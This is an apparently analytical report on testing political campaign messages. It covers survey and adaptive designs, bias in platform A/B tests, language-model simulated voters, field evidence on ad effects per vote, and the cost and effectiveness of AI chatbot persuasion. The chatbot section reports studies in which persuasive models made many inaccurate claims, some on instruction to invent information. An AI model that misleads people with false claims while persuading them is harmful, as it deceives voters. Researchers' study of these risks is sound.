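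Neither equal nor adaptive tests can handle a thousand unrelated variants, but a campaign can test parts of messages instead of whole ones. Ten openings, ten arguments and ten endings make 1,000 combinations. With 25,000 respondents, only 25 people see each combination, but 2,500 see each part. If the effects of the parts simply add up, the campaign can choose the best opening, argument and ending separately. Offer-Westort and colleagues say that adaptive designs need an assumption of this kind when there are so many combinations. The assumption fails if an opening works only with a particular argument. A newer adaptive design, in *Adaptive Randomization in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Gosciak, Molitor and Lundberg, 2026), estimates how much the effect of one element varies with the others, so it could help a campaign find such cases.

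### Tests on advertising platforms

Companies such as Meta and Google offer advertisers tools for comparing ads and charge only for showing the ads. Suppose 1 percent of viewers click on one ad and 1.2 percent click on another. By the same standard as before, detecting the difference takes about 43,000 showings of each ad. At one cent per showing, that costs $430 per ad, less than a hundredth of the price of the survey, and the test also reaches some voters.

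But a click doesn't show that an ad won a vote, and the people most likely to click on a candidate's ad may already support the candidate. A platform's A/B test also has the problem that critics found in the Facebook personality experiments, because the software shows each ad to the people it predicts will respond. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) explains why random assignment doesn't prevent this. The platform randomly decides which users may see ad A and which may see ad B, but an auction decides who actually sees them, and an ad's chance of winning depends partly on the expected response.

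The advertiser can't correct for this, because the platform doesn't reveal which kinds of users it chose. The difference between the two audiences can even reverse the result, as in this invented campaign:

| | Click rate of supporters | Click rate of undecided voters | Supporters among viewers | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A | 5% | 1.2% | 20% | 1.96% |
| Ad B | 4% | 1% | 60% | 2.8% |

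Ad A does better than ad B with both kinds of voter, but the platform reports that B does over 40 percent better overall, because it showed B mostly to supporters.

*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) measured how common these differences are in 181,890 A/B tests that advertisers began on Meta in the spring of 2025. It compared the viewers of the competing ads on characteristics such as age, sex and location, and on 72 numbers that Meta's software uses to summarise a user's behaviour. In 22 percent of these comparisons, the groups differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference.

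In 3,204 of Meta's Lift tests, only 0.16 percent of comparisons did. A Lift test compares people who may see an ad with a control group who may not. When the ad wins an auction for someone in the control group, Meta shows that person the next best ad instead. Because both groups go through the same selection, the test gives a valid estimate of the ad's effect on the audience the software chose. Most Lift tests count website visits, app installations or purchases, but one type surveys users about their opinion of a brand, which is closer to what a campaign wants to know. But a campaign that runs a separate Lift test for each of two ads learns their effects on two different audiences.

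Burtch and colleagues also found a way to reduce the imbalance in A/B tests. When the competing ads had the same objective, targeting, budget, bidding and placement, their audiences did not detectably differ. Only three tests in the sample met all these conditions, and a wider search found just 17 more, so the evidence for this is limited. The researchers, four of whom work for Meta at least part-time, say that matching these settings doesn't guarantee balance.

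They also argue that the imbalance is not a defect. An advertiser who will run the winning ad on the same platform with the same settings wants to know how the ad and the software perform together, and the A/B test measures that. Braun and Schwartz accept that whether the imbalance matters depends on the purpose of the test. The argument works for a shop, because a sale counts whoever buys. It doesn't work for a campaign that wants to persuade, because the software shows ads to people likely to click, not people likely to change their minds. A campaign also can't assume that an ad that won on Facebook will win in the mail or on television. *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), the American Marketing Association's summary of the research, criticizes presenting results "as if they came from balanced experiments". A campaign can still use these tests to find ads that get clicks or donations,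 but not to rank ads by how well they persuade.

### Asking a model instead of a voter

Simulated respondents are language models that answer as voters would. The campaign gives the model a profile, such as a 52-year-old independent from Ohio, shows it a message or a control text, and asks the usual survey question. It repeats this for many profiles and compares the answers given after the message with those given after the control text, as in a survey experiment. At GPT-6 Sol's listed prices, an answer that uses 500 input tokens and 100 output tokens costs a fifth of a cent, so a thousand simulated respondents cost $2 instead of $2,500.

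Adding simulated respondents reduces random error but doesn't correct the model's mistakes about how people react. If the model wrongly predicts that statistics persuade voters more than stories do, a million simulated answers will give the same wrong ranking as a thousand.

Luke Hewitt, who led the study of campaign ads, and others built an archive of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported that GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. The final version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026 and covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation stayed high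 for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training ended, so the model wasn't just recalling published results. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects.

A campaign can correct exaggerated effects by scaling them down, and the exaggeration doesn't affect the ranking if it is the same for every message. The correlation of 0.85 is harder to apply because it covers experiments on many topics, some with large effects and some with none, while a campaign wants to rank messages with the same purpose. Suppose the average effects of different experiments have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the effects of messages within an experiment have a standard deviation of 1 point. A model that predicted each experiment's average perfectly, but predicted the same effect for every message within an experiment, would still reach a correlation of 0.95.

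The *Nature* paper also includes a more relevant test, on 15 megastudies, which are experiments that test many treatments with the same goal at once. The correlations were lower there, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. An older test of ranking also had modest results. In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 who had argued more convincingly in 833 political debates on Debate.org. The model agreed with the majority of voters 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing among the three possible answers. That is about as often as an individual voter did, whereas a message test averages the reactions of hundreds of people.

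Newer studies suggest the same limits. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real participants in three foreign-policy experiments. The simulations predicted the direction of the effects correctly but misestimated their size, and the paper recommends using them to choose which treatments to test on people. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) found that predictions were less accurate on complex issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which campaigns often argue about.

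### Simulated groups are too different from each other

Simulations are least reliable for tailoring, because tailoring depends on how differently groups react to the same message. *The AI interviewer*, an article on using models to question people, reports a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions. A campaign deciding whether to tailor needs the interactions, such as a message working on retired people but not on others, because main effects measure only whether a message works on average.

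*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a September study for the Pew Research Center, found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some opinions look nearly universal. The study measured opinions, not reactions to messages, but if models also exaggerate how differently groups react, they will make tailoring look more effective than it is.

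Suppose a campaign reaches 200,000 voters, half of them retired. Video A has an effect of 0.6 points on the retired and 0.5 on everyone else, while video B has effects of 0.4 and 0.45. A is better in both groups, so tailoring gains nothing. A leads by 0.2 among the retired and 0.05 among the others, so its average lead is 0.125 and each group is 0.075 away from that average. If the simulation triples those distances, A appears to lead by 0.35 among the retired and trail by 0.1 among the others. The campaign would then expect to gain 100 votes by sending the others B instead of A, but would actually lose 50.

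Political profiles can strongly influence a model's answers. Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, had six small open models rate tweets about the war in Ukraine from 1 to 5, as either a left-leaning or a right-leaning social media user. Ordinary tweets averaged 3.36 with the left-leaning profile and 3.43 with the right-leaning one. Tweets with propaganda techniques such as name-calling or appeals to fear averaged 2.41 and 3.43. The gap was smaller for news articles. The study had no human comparison, so real partisans may differ just as much, but a campaign that relied on these models would have to test whether they do.

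Simulating particular people instead of groups hasn't solved the problem. A digital twin is a model that is given a real person's earlier answers and used to predict their later ones. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes five systematic distortions in such twins. In September, Gupta (2026) reported in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* on a new study, which also found that twins don't yet reproduce the views of the people they copy.

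More data can make simulated answers more realistic. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, and the best model's predictions matched the distribution of answers in new studies 36 percent better. But *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that realistic answers don't show that a model can estimate effects correctly. A simulation may correctly estimate that 48 percent of a district supports a candidate and still be wrong about which ad would raise that to 49 percent.

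The choice of simulation can also change which variant wins. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compares two simulated listeners in conversations where a model tries to change the listener's mind. One listener keeps explicit track of its beliefs, and the other is an ordinary model playing the same part. On a 100-point scale, a naive persuader moved the ordinary model 7.6 points towards the persuader's position but moved the belief-tracking one 6.9 points away from it. The leading models also ranked differently as persuaders depending on which kind of listener was used.

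### How accurate a simulation has to be

A simulation doesn't have to be as good as a human test to be useful. Let q be the correlation between the simulated and true effects of the variants in one test. Under the same assumptions as the formula for picking a winner, the simulation is worth as much as testing each variant on this many people:

equivalent respondents = (standard deviation of answers ÷ τ)² × q² ÷ (1 − q²)

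The next table uses an average effect of 1.4 points and answers that vary by 20.

| Correlation with true effects | Equivalent people per variant, spread 0.51 | What they would cost | Equivalent people per variant, spread 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | $200 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 260 | $650 | 1,700 |
| 0.7 | 750 | $1,900 | 4,900 |
| 0.85 | 2,040 | $5,100 | 13,300 |

The last column is larger because people also have trouble telling similar ads apart, so a simulation that can tell them apart replaces more people. A given correlation is presumably also harder to reach when the ads are similar.

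A campaign can subtract these respondents from its human test if the simulation's errors are unrelated to the test's. The $1 million campaign with thirty variants planned to question 1,100 people about each one. A simulation with a correlation of 0.5 would let it question 260 fewer people per variant and save about $20,000, a quarter of its testing budget. A correlation of 0.3 would save only about $6,000. To replace the human test entirely without losing accuracy, the simulation would need a correlation of about 0.76 among ads for the same candidate. The megastudies and the newer tests give no evidence that campaigns can count on a correlation that high.

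Simulations are more useful for choosing which variants to test on people. Suppose a campaign has a model write 300 variants and tests the thirty with the best simulated scores on human respondents. If simulated scores have a correlation of 0.3 with true effects, those thirty will have an average true effect of about 1.8 points, compared with 1.4 for all 300. The model fees come to a few hundred dollars, and a lawyer needs to approve only the thirty. If the variants' true effects vary by only 20% of their average, the gain is about 0.15 points.

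Another method uses model predictions to make the human test more precise. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, treat simulations as unreliable substitutes for people, and work out when predictions make an experiment more precise and how to split a budget between human respondents and predictions. In the simplest version, the model predicts the answers of the people in the test and of many others. Researchers average all the predictions, then correct that average using the model's errors on the people in the test. The share of respondents saved is the square of the correlation between predictions and real answers, so a correlation of 0.5 means the test needs a quarter fewer people, and 0.3 means it needs 9 percent fewer. Bad predictions don't bias the result, since the real answers correct them, but good predictions may add little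 to what a pollster already learns by asking about party and past votes.

For the other two uses, the campaign has to know the correlation, and it can't learn that from a single test. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 and the campaign compares the simulation with its human results for thirty variants. Errors in the human test would lower the observed correlation to about 0.38 on average, and chance could move it to anywhere between roughly 0 and 0.65. A company with an archive of hundreds of tested ads, like the one Hewitt and colleagues analysed, can measure the correlation much better than a campaign can.

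Some vendors of simulated voters instead point to election forecasts. Aaru, which sells simulated populations to companies and campaigns, says its forecast of a 2024 Democratic primary in New York came within a few hundred votes. Such a forecast tests whether simulated voters resemble real ones before either group has seen an ad. To show that a simulation can rank ads, a vendor would have to record its predictions before the human tests, use ads that were not in the model's training data, and publish the correlation within each test, including those where it was close to zero.

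## How much of an effect measured in a survey survives in a campaign?

For ads in the last two months of a general election, probably a fifth or less of the effect measured in a survey survives. In the archive of campaigns' survey tests, the average ad moved vote choice by about 1.4 percentage points. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman 2017) combined field experiments on mail, leaflets, television and online ads late in such elections and found an average effect of 0.28 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.3 to 0.8. The two figures come from different ads and races, so the ratio is rough, but there are good reasons to expect a large drop.

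Paid survey respondents watch the whole ad and answer questions immediately afterward, whereas many voters in a campaign never see the ad. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied a digital campaign in which Facebook could match only 60 percent of the listed voters to accounts. Only 53 percent of the campaign's videos played for at least two seconds with at least half of the video on the screen.

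The remaining effect then fades. When Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas ran television ads in randomly chosen places, support rose by about 5 points, but the gain disappeared within a week. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of a short article or clip from partisan media can last up to a week, still much shorter than most campaigns.

If an ad with a survey effect of 1.4 points reaches 60 percent of the list, 53 percent of those people watch it, and half the effect fades before they vote, the average effect across the list falls to 0.22 points. Repeated showings would raise that figure, but rival ads and news coverage would reduce it, and many voters have already decided by autumn. Survey respondents may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, so the original 1.4 points may be too high.

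### Forty-nine field experiments

Kalla and Broockman collected 40 existing studies of real campaign contact in American elections and added nine of their own on canvassing, in which campaign workers talk to voters at the door. The table shows the averages for those 40.

| Type of election and timing | Average effect in percentage points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
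| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

An effect of 0.13 points means that a campaign persuades about one voter in 800.

One of the new experiments shows the same pattern within a single race. In late August 2016, canvassers in Ohio raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points. By election day, the voters they had talked to were no more favourable to him than the control group. The same canvassing closer to the election had no detectable effect.

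Kalla and Broockman explain this by party labels. In a general election, the label tells most voters whom to support, and by autumn the news has told them whatever else they want to know. Voters have no such label to guide them in a primary, where a party's voters choose its candidate, or on a ballot measure, where they decide on a law directly. If Kalla and Broockman are right, tests of message variants are more useful to a candidate in a crowded primary than to the same candidate in November.

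Only four of the 29 estimates behind the 0.13-point figure concern television or online ads, so the figure is weaker evidence about ads than it appears. Most of the other estimates concern mail and canvassing.

### Ads on real voters' screens

Coppock, Green and Porter (2022), in *Does digital advertising affect vote choice?*, measured votes instead of survey answers. Just before the 2018 midterms, a Democratic-leaning group ran two Facebook and Instagram ads about gun control in randomly chosen ZIP codes in four Florida congressional districts. The researchers compared official results by precinct. They estimated that the ads changed the Democratic vote share by −0.04 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.85. An experiment this imprecise would probably have missed a one-point gain.

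The researchers therefore pooled it with three earlier field experiments on digital ads and got an average of 0.7 points, which would mean a cost of $8.68 per vote. The calculation counts a voter who switches sides as two votes, because the opponent also loses one. This cost estimate is almost certainly too low, because it implies about 10 net votes for every 1,000 times the Florida ads appeared, and a much larger study has since found less than one.

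*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, one with 36,906 participants on Facebook and one with 25,925 on Instagram. For six weeks before the 2020 election, Meta replaced all political ads in the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers with other ads. Removing the political ads had no detectable effect on turnout, vote choice, opinions of the candidates, political knowledge or donations.

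A third group on Facebook lost only the ads that campaigns had targeted using their own data, such as uploaded voter lists. These made up 62 percent of the political ads Facebook users saw, and removing them made no clear difference either. In the sample, people who lost them voted slightly more for Trump. The researchers put this down to chance, because removing all political ads had no such effect.

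These results don't show that the ads wasted money. The estimate is about 14 net votes per $1,000, or roughly $70 per vote. The interval runs from slightly below zero to 30 votes per $1,000, so the ads may have gained no votes or about twice as many as estimated. Only 26 percent of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw were meant to persuade, while 46 percent asked for donations. Most of the ads went to the party's own supporters, and undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds.

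Allcott and colleagues also converted the results of earlier field experiments into the same unit.

| Election | Net votes per 1,000 showings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| US president 2020, broad definition of a presidential ad | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| US president 2020, narrow definition | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| US state legislature, 2012 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Texas Republican primary, 2014 | 0.70 | 1.28 |
| Berlin state election, 2016 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
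| Florida congressional districts, 2018 | −0.38 | 7.96 |
| Mexican municipal elections, 2018 | 23.09 | 14.21 |

None of these estimates is clearly different from zero on its own. Several are close to 0.9, which suggests a small positive effect, but the errors are so large that the agreement could be due to chance.

A pollster once criticized field experiments that deliver only a few ads, arguing that such a small dose can't show what a campaign does. Aggarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by testing an entire campaign. From March 2020, the left-leaning group Acronym spent $8.9 million on 536 ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states, withholding them from a random control group. Voters whom Facebook could match to its users were shown the ads an average of 754 times over eight months.

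Among the 2 million voters in the analysis, turnout changed by −0.06 points, with a standard error of 0.12. It rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump, a difference that is probably real. Acronym spent about $2.70 for each voter on its list, so each extra Biden-leaning voter cost around $670, and some of those voters presumably chose Trump. The researchers could not observe vote choice, so they could not tell whether the ads also persuaded people who would have voted anyway.

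*Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout* (Petrova, 2026) points to larger effects. It reports that people who saw undisclosed ads discouraging voting in 2016 were less likely to vote than people who didn't. But advertisers aimed those ads at particular groups rather than assigning them at random, so the people who saw them may already have been less likely to vote. The Acronym experiment is also a reason to expect a small effect on turnout.

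### Where the $200 per vote comes from

The simulation of the Senate campaign assumed that an average ad gains one vote for every $200 of airtime. The figure comes from *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022), which covers more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. The study had no experiment, so it compared neighbouring counties in different television markets, the areas that the same local stations serve. For example, Indiana and Cambria counties in Pennsylvania have similar voters, but one gets its television from Pittsburgh and the other from Johnstown and Altoona. If a candidate buys more ads in one market than in the other, the difference in how the two counties' votes change is a fair estimate of the extra ads' effect.

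In Senate races, airing 100 more ads than the opponent in the last two months of the campaign added 0.038 points to a candidate's share of the vote, with a standard error of 0.007. Sides and colleagues combined this with the average price of an ad in 2016 and the average population of a television market to estimate a cost of about $200 per vote. The same method gave about $125 per vote in races for governor and $365 in presidential races.

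Given the standard error alone, the Senate figure could be anywhere from about $150 to $310. When the researchers used all counties instead of only those on market borders, the estimated effect was 0.055 points, which would lower the cost to about $140. They consider the border comparison more rigorous. For presidential races, an earlier study with a similar design estimated $170, less than half their figure. All these estimates rest on the assumption that each additional ad works as well as the last. Sides and colleagues found diminishing returns only at very high levels of advertising.

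An estimate of $200 per vote is compatible with a field average close to zero. If a campaign pays 50 cents per voter reached and $200 per vote, its effect is 0.25 points, well inside Kalla and Broockman's interval for late contact. At their best guess of 0.13 points, a vote would cost about $385. The field experiments were too small to tell these figures apart, so one group of researchers can call the effects zero while another calls them worth buying. Lynn Vavreck told The New Republic in *Do Political Ads Even Work?* that "small does not mean inconsequential, especially in a close race."

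In the testing calculations, the price of a vote doesn't affect which plan is best, because it scales the votes from every plan by the same proportion. It does affect how many votes the campaign should expect. The $1 million campaign with free variants gains 8,240 votes at $200 a vote, about 11,000 at $150 and 5,300 at $310.

### Doubling reach or finding a better message

If effects per person are this small, reach may matter more than wording. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay from 2025, argues that researchers spend too much effort measuring how persuasive messages are. Some digital content reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average. A video of average persuasiveness that reaches 100 times the usual audience would change far more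 minds than one that is twice as persuasive but reaches the usual audience.

The evidence on ads fits the first half of the argument. In the 2020 study, the median Facebook user saw 9 political ads a week, and the top 1 percent saw 175 or more. But in the earlier calculations, the best of a hundred variants was only about twice as persuasive as the average one.

A campaign usually has to pay to reach voters. For example, a state legislative candidate who reaches 200,000 voters at 50 cents each spends $100,000 to gain 1,000 votes.

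| Change | Extra cost | Extra votes | Cost per extra vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach 400,000 voters | $100,000 | 1,000 | $100 |
| Test ten free variants on 500 people each and run the winner, which is 50 percent better | $12,500 | 500 | $25 |
| Do both | $112,500 | 2,000 | $56 |

Doubling reach gains more votes, as the essay would predict, but testing gains them at a quarter of the price.

A small campaign gains more votes by spending on reach than on the test. The test costs as much as reaching 25,000 more viewers, and it gains more votes than that extra reach only if the campaign already reaches at least 50,000 voters.

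The essay's comparison also assumes that persuasiveness is always positive and varies within narrow limits. If the average ad late in a general election does almost nothing, some ads probably lose votes, and showing those to more people loses more. Effects per showing may also vary more between elections than the argument allows. Sides and colleagues found that the same advantage in airings had up to 19 times as much effect in races for state treasurer as in presidential ones. In the Mexican elections, Facebook ads about how incumbents had performed gained an estimated 25 to 65 times as many votes per showing as the American presidential ads. That estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that a message telling voters something they don't know can gain far more votes than a familiar one.

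Buying more reach also gets harder. A candidate who already reaches most of a district can either show the same people more ads or go after the remaining voters, who are likely to be harder to find or persuade.

### Does the ad that wins in a survey win in the field?

Testing ads in surveys is still useful if every ad loses the same share of its measured effect in the campaign, because the best ad in the survey is then also the best in the campaign. Testing is less useful if ads lose different shares.

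The ranking of ads probably changes between a survey and a campaign, because surveys hide differences in attention. In Florida, two ads each had a budget of $30,000. The ad about armed teachers got 70,266 full views and the ad about a school lockdown got 47,647. The armed-teachers ad therefore got 47 percent more full views for the same money, about as large an advantage as the 50 percent found by testing ten variants. Suppose a survey had measured an effect of 2.1 points for the lockdown ad and 1.6 for the armed-teachers ad. Multiplying these effects by full views, before any fading, gives about 1,000 votes for the lockdown ad and 1,120 for the armed-teachers ad, which would be the better buy despite its lower survey result. This matters less on television, where viewers can't easily skip an ad.

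Timing may also change how messages rank. A message that works in June because voters haven't heard it may be useless in October, when everybody has. Surveys also usually measure the effect of one viewing, whereas voters may see an ad dozens of times. Baum and colleagues concluded that measuring how effects build up over several exposures would take an unrealistic number of respondents.

There is some evidence that surveys get broad comparisons right. In the archive, ads moved vote choice more in lesser races than in the 2020 presidential race, and Sides and colleagues found the same pattern in election results. But these comparisons are between types of race, not between ads for one candidate.

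Kalla and Broockman's work with the group Working America is also encouraging. The group used early field experiments to find voters who responded to its canvassing, then concentrated on similar voters until election day. Kalla and Broockman later reported that this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race than choosing voters by polling and intuition. However, across the four races in which they measured the targeted canvassing, the average effect was only about 0.9 points, with a standard error of about 1. The early tests were also field experiments rather than surveys, and they identified receptive voters, not better messages.

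A direct check would be very expensive. If two ads gained 0.2 and 0.3 points in the field, and answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, a campaign would need about 630,000 people per ad to detect the difference by the usual standard. In Florida, the estimated effects of the two ads were −0.16 and 0.07 points, each with a standard error of about 1, so the experiment could not show which was better.

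The survey ranking doesn't have to be very good, though, because the alternative is guessing. Stafford describes research by Broockman and others in which political professionals were no better than members of the public at predicting which messages would persuade people, and didn't agree with one another.

Let c be the correlation between ads' true effects in the survey and in the field. If the ads' effects vary as much in the field, relative to their average, as they do in the survey, the earlier formula implies that the winner's expected lead is proportional to c. The table uses the $1 million campaign that tests thirty free variants on 33,000 people.

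| Correlation between survey and field effects | Votes gained |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8,240 |
| 0.5 | 6,410 |
| 0.25 | 5,500 |
| 0.1 | 4,950 |
| No test, one free ad | 5,000 |

Testing ads in a survey beats running an untested ad as long as the correlation between the ads' survey effects and their campaign effects is above about 0.11. A campaign that suspects a low correlation should spend less on the test and more on airtime. It can also improve the correlation at little cost by testing its ads in the weeks when it plans to run them and multiplying each ad's survey effect by the number of complete views it gets per dollar.

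## Are personalised conversations a better buy than ads?

A chatbot is the extreme case of cheap message variants, because it writes a new message for every reply. No two voters read the same text, and the chatbot responds to what the voter has just said instead of to a stored profile. Until recently a campaign needed a volunteer or a paid worker for every such conversation. Because the messages don't exist until the voter answers, the campaign can test only the model and its instructions beforehand.

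### How far a conversation moves opinion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report the 19-model experiments mentioned earlier, the largest of this kind. British adults rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on one of 707 political issues, talked with a model that argued for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points (41 percent) more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points (52 percent). A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

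Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversations over a general message, but their experiments may have been too small to detect one. In those experiments, a 41 percent gain would have been only 1 to 1.6 points.

When Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to argue with facts and evidence, opinion moved by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when they told them only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions based on moral reframing did worse than the simple instruction to persuade. The researchers also tested message variants during the conversation. At each turn the model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model, trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would persuade most. This added 2.3 points for open models but only 0.6 for commercial ones. The researchers suspect that the commercial models' replies were too alike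 for the choice to matter, as happens when a campaign's thirty ads are nearly identical.

A campaign that copies these methods will have trouble with accuracy. In the most persuasive setups, the models made 22 checkable claims per conversation and about 30 percent were inaccurate, which is more than six errors per voter. A lawyer can't check a reply before it goes out unless the voter waits. The errors don't seem to make the models more persuasive, though. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

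Candidates are harder to argue for than policies. Before the 2024 US election, Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk with chatbots that favoured Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. These conversations moved people's preference by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, according to Vargiu and Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after talking with the pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes. In the archive of campaign tests, the average ad in the 2020 presidential race moved ratings by 0.8 points, also on a 100-point scale, so the conversations had roughly three times the effect, though in a different election. Scientific American reported larger effects in Canada and Poland. David Rand, a senior author of both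 this study and the British one, attributed the effects to the many factual claims the chatbots made, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautioned that the effects might not carry over to real campaigns.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* provides the most direct comparison with advertising. In August 2025, the researchers showed some Americans a 30- to 60-second video in favour of in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants, and had others discuss the policy with one of four models. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the conversations raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the conversations had an effect of 13.6 points and the video 5.9, but that comparison is weaker because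 a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. The researchers instead took the video's effect from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the samples.

The same researchers found that the fact-heavy instructions gave no gain on average. In their second experiment, the instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but lowered GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. A campaign therefore has to test several sets of instructions on the model it plans to use, as it would test several ads, instead of copying the best ones from another study.

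### What the voter's data adds

The chatbot needs very little information about the voter in advance. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising the conversations. The simplest gave the model the participant's initial rating and their written reasons for it. The other two also used nine facts, such as age, gender and party, in training either the model or a second model that picked its replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.64), which is under 5 percent of the average effect. One likely reason is that people say what matters to them once they start talking, which soon gives the model more information than a voter file could.

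People who expect more from personal data often cite Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025). *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports an experiment in which 900 Americans debated a social or political question for ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and party. GPT-4 with this information had 81 percent higher odds of winning more agreement than a human without it, which means it was more persuasive in about 64 percent of the cases where the two differed. Without the information, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over people, and the information didn't help human debaters.

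That experiment does show that a well-informed GPT-4 beat ordinary people at debating, but testing whether the information made the difference requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The researchers originally reported a significant gain from the information, but in September 2026 they attributed that result to a calculation error (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). The corrected estimate is 49 percent higher odds, with an interval from 3 percent lower to 128 percent higher. Each condition had only about 150 debates, so the result is consistent with a large gain from personal data as well as the tiny one in the British experiments. The British estimate is far more precise, and its setting is closer to a campaign's. Salvi's participants had to defend a side assigned at random, which voters don't do when talking to a campaign.

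### Getting supporters to act

Conversations may be worth more to a campaign that wants signatures or money. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models argued for real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants could then go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address. The share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher in the first experiment, and 19.7 points higher in the second, than among people who had chatted about something neutral.

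The signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while the changes of opinion came mainly from people who didn't. The model and instructions that changed the most minds were no more likely than others to produce signatures. Arguing with facts changed opinions the most but did the least to increase signatures, adding 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for instructions that let the model combine several techniques. A campaign that wants a fundraising bot should therefore compare bots by the money they raise.

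A model also replaces expensive labour. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that, over text chat, models raised more than three times as much for the charity Save the Children as professional canvassers did. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation, the median in the study's first experiment, costs about £33 in wages.

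### Five cents of computing and three dollars of recruiting

A campaign has to get people to talk before it can persuade them in conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured what this costs in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They first spent $199.74 on Meta ads that invited people to chat, and 55 people wrote at least one message. They then offered people a dollar to chat and got 102 conversations for $96.35 in ads and $168 in gift cards. They also priced recruiting people through the survey site Prolific.

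| How the campaign finds people | Recruiting, per conversation | Computing | Total | Cost per vote at 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta ads | $3.63 | $0.05 | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta ads and a small payment | $2.59 | $0.05 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.34 | $0.05 | $2.39 | $48 |

Recruiting makes up about 98 percent of the cost, so a free model would lower the $74 only to about $73.

The last column is the total divided by an effect of five percentage points. Chen and colleagues took that effect from their own survey experiment on college tuition for undocumented immigrants, in which a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support by about 13 points immediately, with about 5 points remaining a month later. A three-minute video of a teacher worked equally well. For ads, they assumed a price of $50 per thousand showings, or 5 cents each, and an effect of 0.05 points, which gives $100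 per vote.

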